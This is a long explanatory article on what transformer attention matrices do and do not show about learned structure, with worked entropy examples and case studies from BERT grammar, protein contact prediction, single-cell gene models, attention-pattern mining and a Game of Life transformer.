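# Interpreting attention matrices as evidence of learned structure, and the limits of that inference

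## What an attention matrix records and what is inferred from it

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the amino acids of a protein, and computes a vector for each position. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their distinctive parts are attention heads, which move information between positions. For each input, a head computes a table of weights, called its attention matrix or attention map, with one row and one column per position. The weights in a position's row set how much it draws on each of the others.

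Attention matrices are easy to extract and plot, and researchers have long searched them for signs of what a model has learned. If a head's largest weights go from verbs to their objects, the model may have learned some grammar. If they go from each cell of a cellular automaton (a grid in which one rule updates every cell from its neighbours) to the cells next to it, the model may have learned the update rule. People also infer from a blurred or featureless matrix that the model has learned nothing. Whether either inference is sound depends on what the weights represent.

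### Inside a transformer layer

A model first splits its input into tokens (in text, words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the architecture, used vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

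A layer has two parts. The attention heads first move information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. In the original transformer, the MLP expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The names come from databases, where a query retrieves the values whose keys match it. The match between position $i$ and position $j$ is a score, and a function called softmax turns a row of scores into weights:

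$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length, since very large scores would leave the softmax almost no gradient to learn from. Softmax makes every weight positive and every row sum to 1. The matrix $A$ is the attention matrix. The head then uses it to average the value vectors, and a fourth learned matrix $W_O$ converts the average back to the size of the residual stream:

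$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Several heads run in parallel in each layer, and their outputs simply add. The original model had 8 heads per layer. BERT, the language model in many of the early attention studies, has 12 in each of its 12 layers in its "base" size, which makes 144 attention matrices for every sentence. Current models also rescale the residual stream before each part of the layer. With that step included, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, write a whole layer as

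$$H = X + \text{Heads}(\text{Norm}(X)), \qquad X' = H + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(H))$$

where $X$ holds the residual streams of all positions.

Causal masking and position information also affect what attention matrices look like. A model that generates text one token at a time must not use later tokens, so a causal mask sets their scores to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, and only the lower left triangle of the matrix can contain nonzero weights. BERT has no causal mask. On its own, attention ignores token order, so shuffling the input only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore supply position information, either by adding it to the token vectors or, in the now common rotary scheme (RoPE), by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions.

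### One row, worked by hand

If a position can attend to four positions with scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10.39. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Scores of 5, 3, 3 and 3 would give the same row, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Raising the first score in the original example from 2 to 4 increases the first weight to about 0.95.

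Attention entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A row with all its weight on one position has entropy 0, and a uniform row over $n$ positions has the maximum entropy, $\log n$. The row above has an entropy of about 0.92 nats, and the maximum for four positions is about 1.39. Entropy can therefore be two thirds of the maximum even when one position has clearly the largest weight.

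Entropies from inputs of different lengths can be compared only after dividing each by its maximum. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, needed this step for two datasets with 4 and 35 blocks of features, whose maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6. The study also warns against averaging the matrices of many inputs before computing the entropy, because this can make a sharp head look diffuse. If a head puts all its weight on position 1 for one input and on position 2 for another, each row has entropy 0, but the averaged row is split evenly between the two positions and has an entropy of 0.69.

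Causal masks can cause a similar error. Row $i$ of a masked matrix can attend to only $i$ positions, so its maximum entropy is $\log i$. Dividing every row's entropy by $\log n$ gives an exactly uniform causal matrix over five tokens an average score of about 0.59 instead of 1.

### The common shapes

A few shapes turn up again and again. The table gives idealised versions for a causal model reading five tokens.

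| Shape | Weights in the fifth row | Entropy of that row (nats) | Look of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Thin stripe one step below the diagonal |
| Local window of three | 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | Band along the diagonal |
| First token | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Vertical stripe down the left edge |
| Uniform | 0.2 each | 1.61 | Even triangle, paler towards the bottom |

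A previous-token head and a first-token head both have an entropy of 0, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. Entropy also doesn't measure how far away a head attends. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures distance and entropy separately because a head in an image model can attend only to nearby patches and still spread its weight evenly among them.

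Real heads approximate these shapes. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted BERT's matrices into vertical stripes, diagonals, mixtures of the two, blocks (each sentence attending within itself) and a "heterogeneous" class with no fixed form. They labelled about 400 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The heterogeneous class, which they thought most likely to carry grammar, made up between 32% and 61% of the matrices depending on the task, a range they called an upper bound. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows similar patterns in Gemma-3-4B, a more recent model: a first-token stripe, a diagonal of tokens attending to themselves, a uniform spread and an irregular scatter. The boundaries between patterns are not sharp, though. *ART* (2026), a study of factual accuracy in language models, treats uniform and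 local attention as two ends of a continuous scale.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the entropy of BERT's attention heads and found very broad heads mainly in the lower layers, with at most 10% of their weight on any single word. The uniform heads in Gemma-3-4B are also mostly in lower layers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* describes early layers as more focused, but the measurements seem the better guide, at least for those two models.

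### The two inferences

In the positive inference, a researcher finds the expected pattern and concludes that the model learned the rule. The expected pattern is the attention matrix that a stated hypothesis predicts before anyone looks at the model's attention. Vaswani and colleagues drew a loose version of this inference in 2017, when they wrote that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences.

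*Attention Mechanisms*, by Fleuret, gives a cleaner teaching example. Each input is a curve with two triangles and two rectangles on it, and the model must redraw the curve with both shapes in each pair at the pair's average height. This requires combining information from distant positions, so triangles should attend to triangles and rectangles to rectangles. A network without attention did poorly. A slightly smaller network with one attention layer reached nearly zero error, and its attention matrix showed the predicted pairs.

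The negative inference runs from "the pattern is missing or diffuse" to "the model did not learn the rule". It looks like the mirror image of the positive one, but the two can differ greatly in strength. Bayes' rule shows how:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned} \mid \text{pattern})}{P(\text{not learned} \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{not learned})} \times \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}$$

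Suppose, hypothetically, that an attention pattern appears in 30% of models that have learned a rule and in 2% of those that have not. Seeing the pattern multiplies the odds that a model has learned the rule by 15. Not seeing it divides those odds by only 1.4, because 70% of the models that learned the rule also lack the pattern. A pattern that rarely appears without the rule is therefore strong evidence of learning, but its absence is strong evidence against learning only if models that learned the rule rarely lack it.

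Some attention patterns would often appear even if the head had not learned the hypothesized rule. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a diagonal stripe appears whenever a head's queries and keys each barely change from one position to the next and the model uses rotary position encoding. In one Qwen-2.5 head with a strong diagonal, the similarity across positions was 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. These conditions don't require the head to have learned a rule, so a diagonal is weak support for any hypothesis that predicts it.

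Searching through many heads makes chance matches even more likely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper collects cases in which methods for explaining neural networks produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends running every analysis on such a network as a control. It also calls this a low bar, and a result from Clark and colleagues supports this. They trained a small parser to find each word's grammatical parent from BERT's attention matrices and standard word vectors. It got 77% right, against 30% when most of BERT's weights were random. A parser given only word vectors and the distances between words got 58%, so the 19-point gap between 58% and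 77% is a better measure of what the attention matrices add.

Untrained networks can also show structure. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that a single attention layer with random weights made vectors at neighbouring positions resemble each other, raising a score for this resemblance from 0.39 to at least 0.84. The result concerns the vectors, not the attention weights, but it would be wrong to read a map of these similarities as evidence that the network had learned word order.

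An attention pattern is much less likely to be an accident if a hypothesis predicted it in an unusual setting. Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They doubted that matrices from one passage of ordinary prose could establish this behavior, so they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The heads still attended where the hypothesis predicted.

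Untrained attention is close to uniform because small random weights produce scores near zero, and softmax turns nearly equal scores into nearly equal weights. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this for causal models, with or without rotary encoding. Before training, position $i$ gives about $1/i$ of its weight to each position it can see. A uniform matrix therefore looks like an untrained one, but this only tells us about $P(\text{uniform} \mid \text{not learned})$. To infer from a uniform matrix that a model has not learned a rule, we also need to know how often models that have learned it look uniform.

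Trained attention matrices sometimes spread their weights broadly or almost uniformly, at least in some rows. In BERT's last layer, attention from the special token at the start of the input has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, where the maximum for a full 128-token segment is 4.85. Clark and colleagues point out that BERT uses this token's vector to judge whether two passages belong together, so it makes sense for the token to attend broadly. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two attention models for brain signals had nearly uniform weights after training. Versions with the weights fixed at exactly uniform, in both training and testing, predicted about as well, so training the attention weights had added almost nothing useful, and whatever the models had learned was in their other parts.

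### Three separate claims

An attention matrix records only where a head attends. Much of the confusion about attention matrices comes from conflating this with what the head passes on and what the whole model computes.

The information a head passes on depends on the value vectors and the output matrix, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is completely separable from where the head attends. Two heads could have identical attention matrices that focus on the previous token, while one copies the identity of the previous word and the other copies only whether it is plural. A token with a large attention weight can also add almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is small.

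An attention matrix is even weaker evidence about the whole model. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have no attention matrix. Heads also use one another's output. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found rely on a previous-token head in the layer below, which writes the identity of the preceding token into each position so that the induction head's keys can match on it. The previous-token head's own matrix shows only that it attends one step back, not that it helps copy repeated text. A sharp matrix also doesn't show that the model needs the head. In the TabPFN study, two heads in the same layer had equally low entropy on one dataset, 0.22 of the maximum, and the study uses entropy as only one of several signals for locating the computation.

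Clark and colleagues limited their claim to what information BERT had learned. They considered it an important finding if a head tracks a grammatical relation, even if the model does not always use that head when making predictions.

Even when attention is uniform, a model's output can depend on its input unevenly. In one causal layer with uniform weights and no residual stream, the last of three positions draws a third of its content from each token. With a second identical layer on top, the last position averages three vectors, two of which are already averages that include the first token, so the shares become 61%, 28% and 11%. Chowdhury shows that this skew towards the start grows with depth, and that the residual stream adds a second peak at the final token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model has this U-shaped dependence on its input, although each of its attention matrices is close to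 uniform.

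## Attention maps that match known structure in language, proteins and cells

The most direct test of the positive inference is to compare attention matrices with annotations the model was not trained on. Linguists have marked the grammatical relations in large collections of sentences, structural biologists have measured the folded shapes of proteins, and geneticists have catalogued genes that regulate one another. A researcher runs a trained model on many such inputs, records every head's matrix and counts how often the large weights fall on annotated pairs. That count means little without a baseline, which is the score a head could reach without having learned the structure.

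### Grammar in BERT and in translation models

Dependency grammar links each word of a sentence to one other word, its parent. In "she ate the old bread", the parent of "bread" is "ate", because "bread" is its direct object, and the parent of both "the" and "old" is "bread". Clark and colleagues used each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a parser without further training, taking the other word that receives the largest weight from a given word as the head's prediction. About 8% of the words in their data span several tokens, so they first computed word-level weights by summing the weights to a split word's tokens and averaging the weights from them. They then compared the predictions with annotated Wall Street Journal text, testing each link both from word to parent and from parent to word.

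No single attention head did well on grammar overall. The best one found the right grammatical parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Some heads did far better on single relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy.

Word order alone could explain part of this, because many words sit at a predictable distance from their parents. The fixed-offset baseline always picks the word *k* places away, using whichever *k* works best for the relation. For determiners, the best choice is the next word, which is correct in "the bread" but wrong in "the old bread", and it scores 51.7%. A head that always attended to the next word would score the same without encoding any grammar. For direct objects, the best choice is two words back, which scores 40.0%.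 The heads for these two relations beat their baselines by more than 40 points. For noun compounds such as "stock market", however, the best head scored 70.4% and the baseline 70.2%. The most accurate head linked particles to their verbs ("up" to "gave" in "gave up") 99.1% of the time, but always picking the previous word scores 91.4%.

Two more studies from the same year used this baseline. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined models that translate English into Russian, German or French, looking mainly at the 48 heads that process the English sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic only if it beat the best fixed offset by at least 10%. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tested a larger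 BERT with 384 heads. They ignored the direction of each link and added a second baseline, the best head in a network of the same size with random weights.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The first column of scores comes from Clark's study, the second from Htut's, and the third from Voita's English–Russian model, in whichever direction worked better.

| Relation | BERT-base: best head / offset | BERT-large: best head / offset / random weights | Translation model: best head / offset |
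|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 / 51.7 | 96.3 / 56.7 / 12.6 | not tested |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 / 12.9 | 78 / 41 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 / 16.8 | 52 / 35 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 / 11.1 | 82 / 72 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 / 11.8 | 52 / 46 |

The direct-object result clearly holds in all three studies, and the determiner result in both studies that tested it. Subjects show a smaller but consistent gain. In a translation model trained on film subtitles, the best subject head reached 77%, compared with 45% for the offset. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because 53% of subjects in subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in their other data, so the model needs to find the subject more often, but they did not test this. For adjectives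 and adverbs, heads beat the offsets by only 5 to 10 points, which is weak evidence for a grammatical head.

The random-weight column is a weaker control than the rule that ignores the words. Random heads score between 11% and 17% on these relations, while the rule scores between 40% and 79%. A trained head could easily beat the random network just by attending to the previous word. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half their weight on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token.

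A head that beats a fixed offset may still be using another shortcut. For example, a head that attends to the nearest verb on the left would find the verb for many direct objects at varying distances, using word class and direction but no grammatical relation. The comparisons in the table do not include such a rule. Clark's group did compare a head with rules of this sort for coreference, which links expressions that refer to the same thing. Its best head picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention and 52% for matching the main word, so the head had clearly learned more than string matching. A simple system of four handwritten rules scored slightly higher, at 69%.

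These studies also show that a model may have learned a structure even if no single head's matrix matches it well. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree for each sentence from each head's matrix by choosing the links with the largest total weight. The best trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the method was given the true root of the sentence and the chain was not. But a model can spread grammar over many heads. Clark's group combined all 144 matrices in a parser that learned one weight per head and direction and used no information about the words. It found the correct parent for 61% of words, against 34.5% for the best single head.

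RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT trained for longer on more data, is another example. It does better than BERT on a wide range of language tasks, yet its best direct-object head scored 69.3%, against 86.4% for BERT, and its best determiner head scored 74.4%, against 96.3%. Ranking the two models' knowledge of grammar by their best heads would probably put them in the wrong order.

### Picking the best of many heads

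Every head in the table is the winner of a search. If a model has 144 independent heads and each has a 1% chance of passing some threshold by accident, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 0.76$$

If each head has a 1% chance of matching a relation by accident, the chance of at least one false match is about 76% with 144 independent heads and 98% with 384. Searching for 15 relations in both directions raises the number of comparisons to 4,320 for BERT-base. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall chance of a false match below 1% with 144 heads, the chance for each head must be below about 0.007%. Real heads are not independent, since Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns. The true risk is therefore probably below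 76%, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

Chance has little effect on scores for common relations, because a head's accuracy varies little when measured over many examples. Even the best of 384 random heads found only 12.9% of direct objects. Chance matters more for rare relations. Htut and colleagues report that training BERT further on a task about whether one sentence implies another raised its best score on clausal subjects ("what she said" in "what she said surprised him") from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every score they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test set contained only 27 examples. The improvement would then be four more clauses identified correctly, with each score taken from the best of 384 heads. A random network reached 22.2% on the same relation, close to the offset baseline's 25.9%.

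Correcting for the number of heads tested rules out lucky matches, but not matches produced by a fixed positional pattern. A head that always attends to the previous word will pass any significance test against random guessing, however strict, because it links adjectives to their nouns more often than chance. A sound comparison therefore needs a baseline for positional patterns as well as a correction for searching over many heads. Choosing the head on one set of inputs and scoring it on another also corrects for the search, and the protein studies did this on a large scale.

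Researchers can also adjust the expected pattern after seeing the results. In the phrase "the dog's bone", the annotation that Clark's group used treats "dog" as the dependent word, while BERT's best possessive head picks out the "'s". The group counted "'s" as correct, which gave the head a score of 80.5%, compared with 47.7% for the offset baseline. Counting it is linguistically reasonable, but it makes this result less of a prediction than the one for direct objects.

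### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, bringing together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. Biologists count two amino acids as in contact if they lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein. Protein language models take only the chain as input, and most are trained to fill in hidden amino acids, so they get no direct information about shape. Learning contacts still helps with this task, because amino acids that touch constrain each other during evolution, so each helps to predict the other.

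Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, looked for contacts in five such models. They counted only pairs at least six positions apart in the chain, and only attention weights above 0.3:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of weights above 0.3 that join amino acids in contact}}{\text{number of weights above 0.3}}$$

In each model's best head, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, compared with 1.3% of all pairs in the data that are in contact. The difference remained highly significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads.

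Vig and colleagues also wanted an untrained baseline, but neither a model with random weights nor one trained on shuffled sequences produced any attention weights above 0.3, so there was nothing to score. They point out that this shows strong weights don't arise by chance, but not whether they mark contacts. For the baseline, they instead shuffled the weights within each row of the trained models' attention matrices. Shuffling destroys positional patterns along with all others, so beating this baseline doesn't rule out positional patterns as the explanation.

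A different shortcut may explain another of their findings. In the TapeBert model, a single head put 64% of its strong attention on amino acids that the cell chemically modifies after making the protein, although these occupy only 0.8% of positions. The same head put 83% of its attention on cysteine, one of the 20 common amino acids, which makes up 1.3% of the data. The head may respond only to cysteine and match the modified sites because many of them are cysteines. Comparing its attention to modified and unmodified cysteines would show whether it responds to the modification or just to cysteine.

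The contact result has much stronger support. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, used attention matrices to predict contacts in proteins they had set aside for testing. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters and 660 heads. For each protein they took all 660 matrices and made each one symmetric, since contact has no direction. They then subtracted from each entry the amount that its row and column averages would predict, which removes positions that attract weight from everywhere. A logistic regression combined the results:

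$$P(i \text{ touches } j) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{660} w_k M^{(k)}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $M^{(k)}$ is the corrected matrix of head $k$, $w_k$ is its learned weight, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability. A penalty on large weights reduced most of them to zero, leaving 102 heads in use. The team trained the regression on 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on 14,842 others.

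For a protein of length *L*, the team took the *L* most probable pairs at least 24 positions apart and measured what percentage were real contacts. The main comparison was Gremlin, an established statistical method that fits a separate model to each protein's evolutionary relatives.

| Method | Correct among the top *L* long-range pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| ESM-1b, regression on 20 proteins | 41.1 |
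| Gremlin, with carefully prepared sets of relatives | 39.3 |
| Gremlin, with relatives drawn only from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3 |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten top heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1 with 34 layers, regression on 20 proteins | 34.7 |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, regression on 20 proteins | 13.2 |
| TAPE transformer, regression on 20 proteins | 11.2 |

Several results suggest that the regression isn't learning the contacts itself, even though it is trained on measured structures. A plain average of ten heads does nearly as well, with the regression used only to choose them. A regression trained on Gremlin's predictions instead of measured structures scored 39.9%. One trained on a single protein scored 39.2%, although this depended heavily on the protein. Over 100 such regressions, the average was 35.6% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The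 same procedure finds few contacts when applied to weak models, so it cannot be creating them.

Neither chance nor position explains these numbers well. The heads were chosen on 20 proteins and tested on thousands of others, so any of the 660 heads that matched contacts only by chance should have done poorly in the test. Long-range contacts fall in different places in different proteins, so a fixed offset should find few of them. Gremlin is also a much stronger baseline than an offset, because it is designed to extract contacts from evolutionary statistics. ESM-1b outperformed the best version of Gremlin only slightly, and did better on only 55% of proteins, but matching a specialised method is already strong evidence that the attention matrices contain contact information.

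Contact precision also rose during training as the model got better at predicting hidden amino acids. This is relevant to the Bayesian comparison between models that have learned a rule and models that have not, because here the pattern becomes clearer as the model improves at its task. Rao and colleagues found that even wrongly predicted pairs usually lie within a few positions of a true contact. In one exception, the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the model had found contacts between the two.

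The TAPE transformer in the last row is the model that Vig's group calls TapeBert. In its best head, 44.7% of the strong weights fell on contacts, yet only about 11% of the long-range predictions from the regression over all its heads are correct. The results probably differ because Vig's measure covers only the pairs to which a head attends strongly, which may be very few, while Rao's requires *L* predictions for every protein. A high score on Vig's measure shows that a head's strong weights are informative, but the head may still miss most of the contacts.

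A layer of a protein model can also contain structural information that its attention matrices don't show. Vig and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict contacts from each layer of TapeBert, using either its attention weights or its vectors. The attention weights held contact information mainly in the last one or two layers, while the vectors accumulated it gradually over many layers. Someone who looked only at the middle layers' attention matrices would wrongly conclude that those layers had no information about contacts.

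### Gene regulation in single cells

Single-cell models apply the same architecture to measurements of gene activity. The input is one cell, and each token is a gene with its activity level, so an attention matrix has one row and one column per gene. Many biologists hope to read a regulatory network from this matrix, meaning a map of which genes switch which others on or off. But the activity of two genes often rises and falls together without either regulating the other, for example because a third gene controls both. Attention could easily reflect this co-expression instead of regulation.

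A 2026 review, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, illustrates the usual practice with scGPT, one of the best-known models. The review pools attention weights by cell state and compares ordinary cells with cells in which a regulator called BHLHE40 has been suppressed. It then lists the 20 most affected genes and checks them against the regulator's known targets. An overlap is encouraging, but its value depends on how many known targets would appear in a list of 20 genes chosen only because they are very active or very variable.

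Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, chose heads more carefully. Their model, trained on more than 50 million cells, produces a network by averaging either all its heads or a selection of them. They made the selection using one cell type from each dataset and half of Omnipath, a database of around 90,000 curated gene connections. They then used the same heads for the other cell types, so the selection could not simply fit the test data. They report better networks than earlier methods on most of their benchmarks. Such benchmarks cannot fully separate regulation from co-expression, because genes that regulate each other are often active together.

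*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other. It used data from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time in a line of human leukaemia cells and recorded which other genes changed. For each of 280 suppressed genes, the study ranked the other genes by the attention that Geneformer, another single-cell model, placed between each of them and the suppressed gene. Each ranking's score was the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranked above a randomly chosen gene that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

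Attention scored 0.704, and plain correlation between the two genes' activity levels, which needs no neural network, scored 0.703. Three baselines that give the same ranking whichever gene is suppressed scored higher, between 0.81 and 0.88. They rank genes by their average activity, by how often the measurement misses them, and by how much their activity varies. Variance scored best. Like the fixed offset in grammar, it succeeds because of a regularity in the data (variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change) and doesn't use the relation that attention supposedly captures.

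Kendiukhov tested whether attention added anything to these simple features, using 559,720 pairs of genes. The simple features together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by −0.0004. The same evaluation detected pairwise signals that Kendiukhov had planted in synthetic data, so it could find an effect. Removing heads that seemed regulatory did not harm the predictions either.

The full title of an earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), claims that attention carries no regulatory signal of its own. The journal title claims only that attention is no better than simple gene features at predicting which genes an experiment will change. This narrower claim fits the results better. Two rankings can have equal scores and still disagree about individual genes, and attention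 did worse than correlation in experiments that activated genes but better in a line of retinal cells. A gene may also barely change when its real regulator is altered, if the cell compensates. The experiments are therefore evidence against using attention to predict the effects of suppressing a gene, but they don't show that the models learned no regulation.

Results were better on the separate task of recovering curated regulatory links, where one late layer of Geneformer scored 0.694 on brain tissue. Attention networks also improved, by a factor of up to 1.85 on one measure, when Kendiukhov grouped similar cells and computed a network within each group before combining the networks. Random groups gave no such benefit. As in the earlier averaging problem, pooling cells in different states blurs patterns that are clear within each state. The choice of measure also matters considerably. In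 one set of scGPT runs, using 1,000 cells instead of 200 made the highest-ranked links less accurate in all nine runs, while the score for the full ranking improved.

### Mining patterns without an annotation

All of these studies start with a relation that someone has already described. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues instead had a program look for recurring patterns first. They treated attention matrices as images and trained a vision model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden patches covering half of each image. The training data were 72 million matrices that the StarCoder2 programming models produced while processing Java code. The largest of these models has 1,920 heads, far too many to inspect by hand.

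The trained program turns a matrix into a short numerical description, and a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions separately for each head. The clusters included familiar diagonals and vertical stripes, as well as nested squares that the authors had not seen described before. When they fed the models random tokens as a control, few clear structures appeared and the squares vanished, although one diagonal pattern still resembled a cluster from real code. The squares therefore depend on something in the code, but the control does not establish whether that is its layout, repeated tokens or grammar.

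The team then used the clusters to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of code correctly. Half the completions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The predictions were 55% to 60% accurate for variable names and text strings, and reached just over 70% for the ends of lines with the largest model. The clusters therefore carry information about performance, but this could be because ordinary, predictable code produces both a recognisable attention pattern and an easy completion, without one causing the other.

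AP-MAE is therefore most useful for deciding which heads deserve closer study. Katzy and colleagues say that the method identifies patterns and does not reveal mechanisms, and they describe one diagonal as resembling an induction head based on its appearance. A diagonal can arise in several ways, so confirming an induction head takes a test such as the repeated random tokens that Elhage's group used. The clusters also depend on how the vision model measures similarity. It put nested squares of different sizes into separate clusters, although they may reflect the same behaviour at different scales.

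## Experiments where the rule is known and the expected pattern appears

Grammatical annotations and protein contacts do not determine which positions a model must use to predict a hidden word or amino acid. In small artificial tasks, researchers generate the training data with a function they choose, so they know which inputs each output depends on and can write down the expected attention pattern before training.

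Cellular automata are popular for these experiments because their rules are short and local. In an elementary automaton, a row of cells holds zeros and ones, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible configurations, so a table with eight entries specifies the whole rule, and there are $2^8 = 256$ such tables. Conway's Game of Life uses a two-dimensional grid, where a cell's next state depends only on the 3 by 3 block centred on it, which has $2^9 = 512$ configurations. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

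Automata also allow a strict test of whether a model has learned the rule. Jacob Springer, who trained small networks on the Game of Life, argues in TechTalks' *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020) that a network that fails even once has not learned it. A less strict measure, such as accuracy per cell, can hide many errors. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, asked models to continue an 8 by 8 automaton for eight steps, or 512 cells in total, under rules absent from the training data. A convolutional network, which has local windows built in, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly one step ahead but completed only 18.9% of the eight-step sequences without a mistake. Even at 99.9% accuracy per cell, about 40% of the sequences would contain a mistake if errors were independent, because $0.999^{512} \approx 0.60$.

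### A transformer for the Game of Life

The 2025 post *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples* describes a transformer trained to predict the next state of random grids of up to 16 by 16 cells, and plots its attention matrix. Each cell is one token, so the matrix for the largest grid is 256 by 256.

The expected pattern follows from the rule. If a head gives each cell in the 3 by 3 block a weight of 1/9, its output can encode the proportion of those cells that are alive. In a grid flattened row by row, a block becomes three runs of three tokens, spaced 16 tokens apart, so the matrix should show bands parallel to the diagonal. Uniform attention would put 9/256, or 3.5%, of its weight on the block, which is the chance level. A perfect head would put 100% there, but its attention would not look especially sharp, with an entropy of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$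 nats (40% of the maximum) and no weight above 1/9.

The learned matrix resembled this neighbour average, which is nearly everything the later layers need. If $N$ is the number of live cells in the block, including the centre, the Game of Life reduces to three cases:

$$N = 3: \text{alive}, \qquad N = 4: \text{unchanged}, \qquad \text{otherwise: dead}$$

Attention can supply $N$, and the residual stream supplies the cell's own state, which matters only when $N = 4$.

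But the matrix does not show whether the later layers apply this table. Guo and Liu count 262,144 rules in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours, and the same neighbour average would work for all of them. The matrix is therefore good evidence that the model learned which cells matter, but no evidence about which of these rules it applies to them.

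Readers made a similar objection in a Hacker News thread about the post, as shown on the site frontpage. One commenter pointed out that the attention matrix leaves out many of the learned parameters, and that the author had instead judged success by a long run of perfect training batches and 100 error-free games of 100 steps each. If the shape of the matrix proved that the model ran the Game of Life, those tests would have been unnecessary. Another commenter, gwern, asked for a test of every possible 3 by 3 block, because a small numerical error might make the model get one rare case wrong.

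The author replied that linear probes had recovered both the number of neighbours and the cell's previous state from the vectors after the attention layer. The author also extended the test to 10,000 random grids, each run for 100 steps, and found no errors. Zero failures in that many independent games puts the failure rate below about 0.03% per game with 95% confidence, at least for games whose starting grids are generated the same way.

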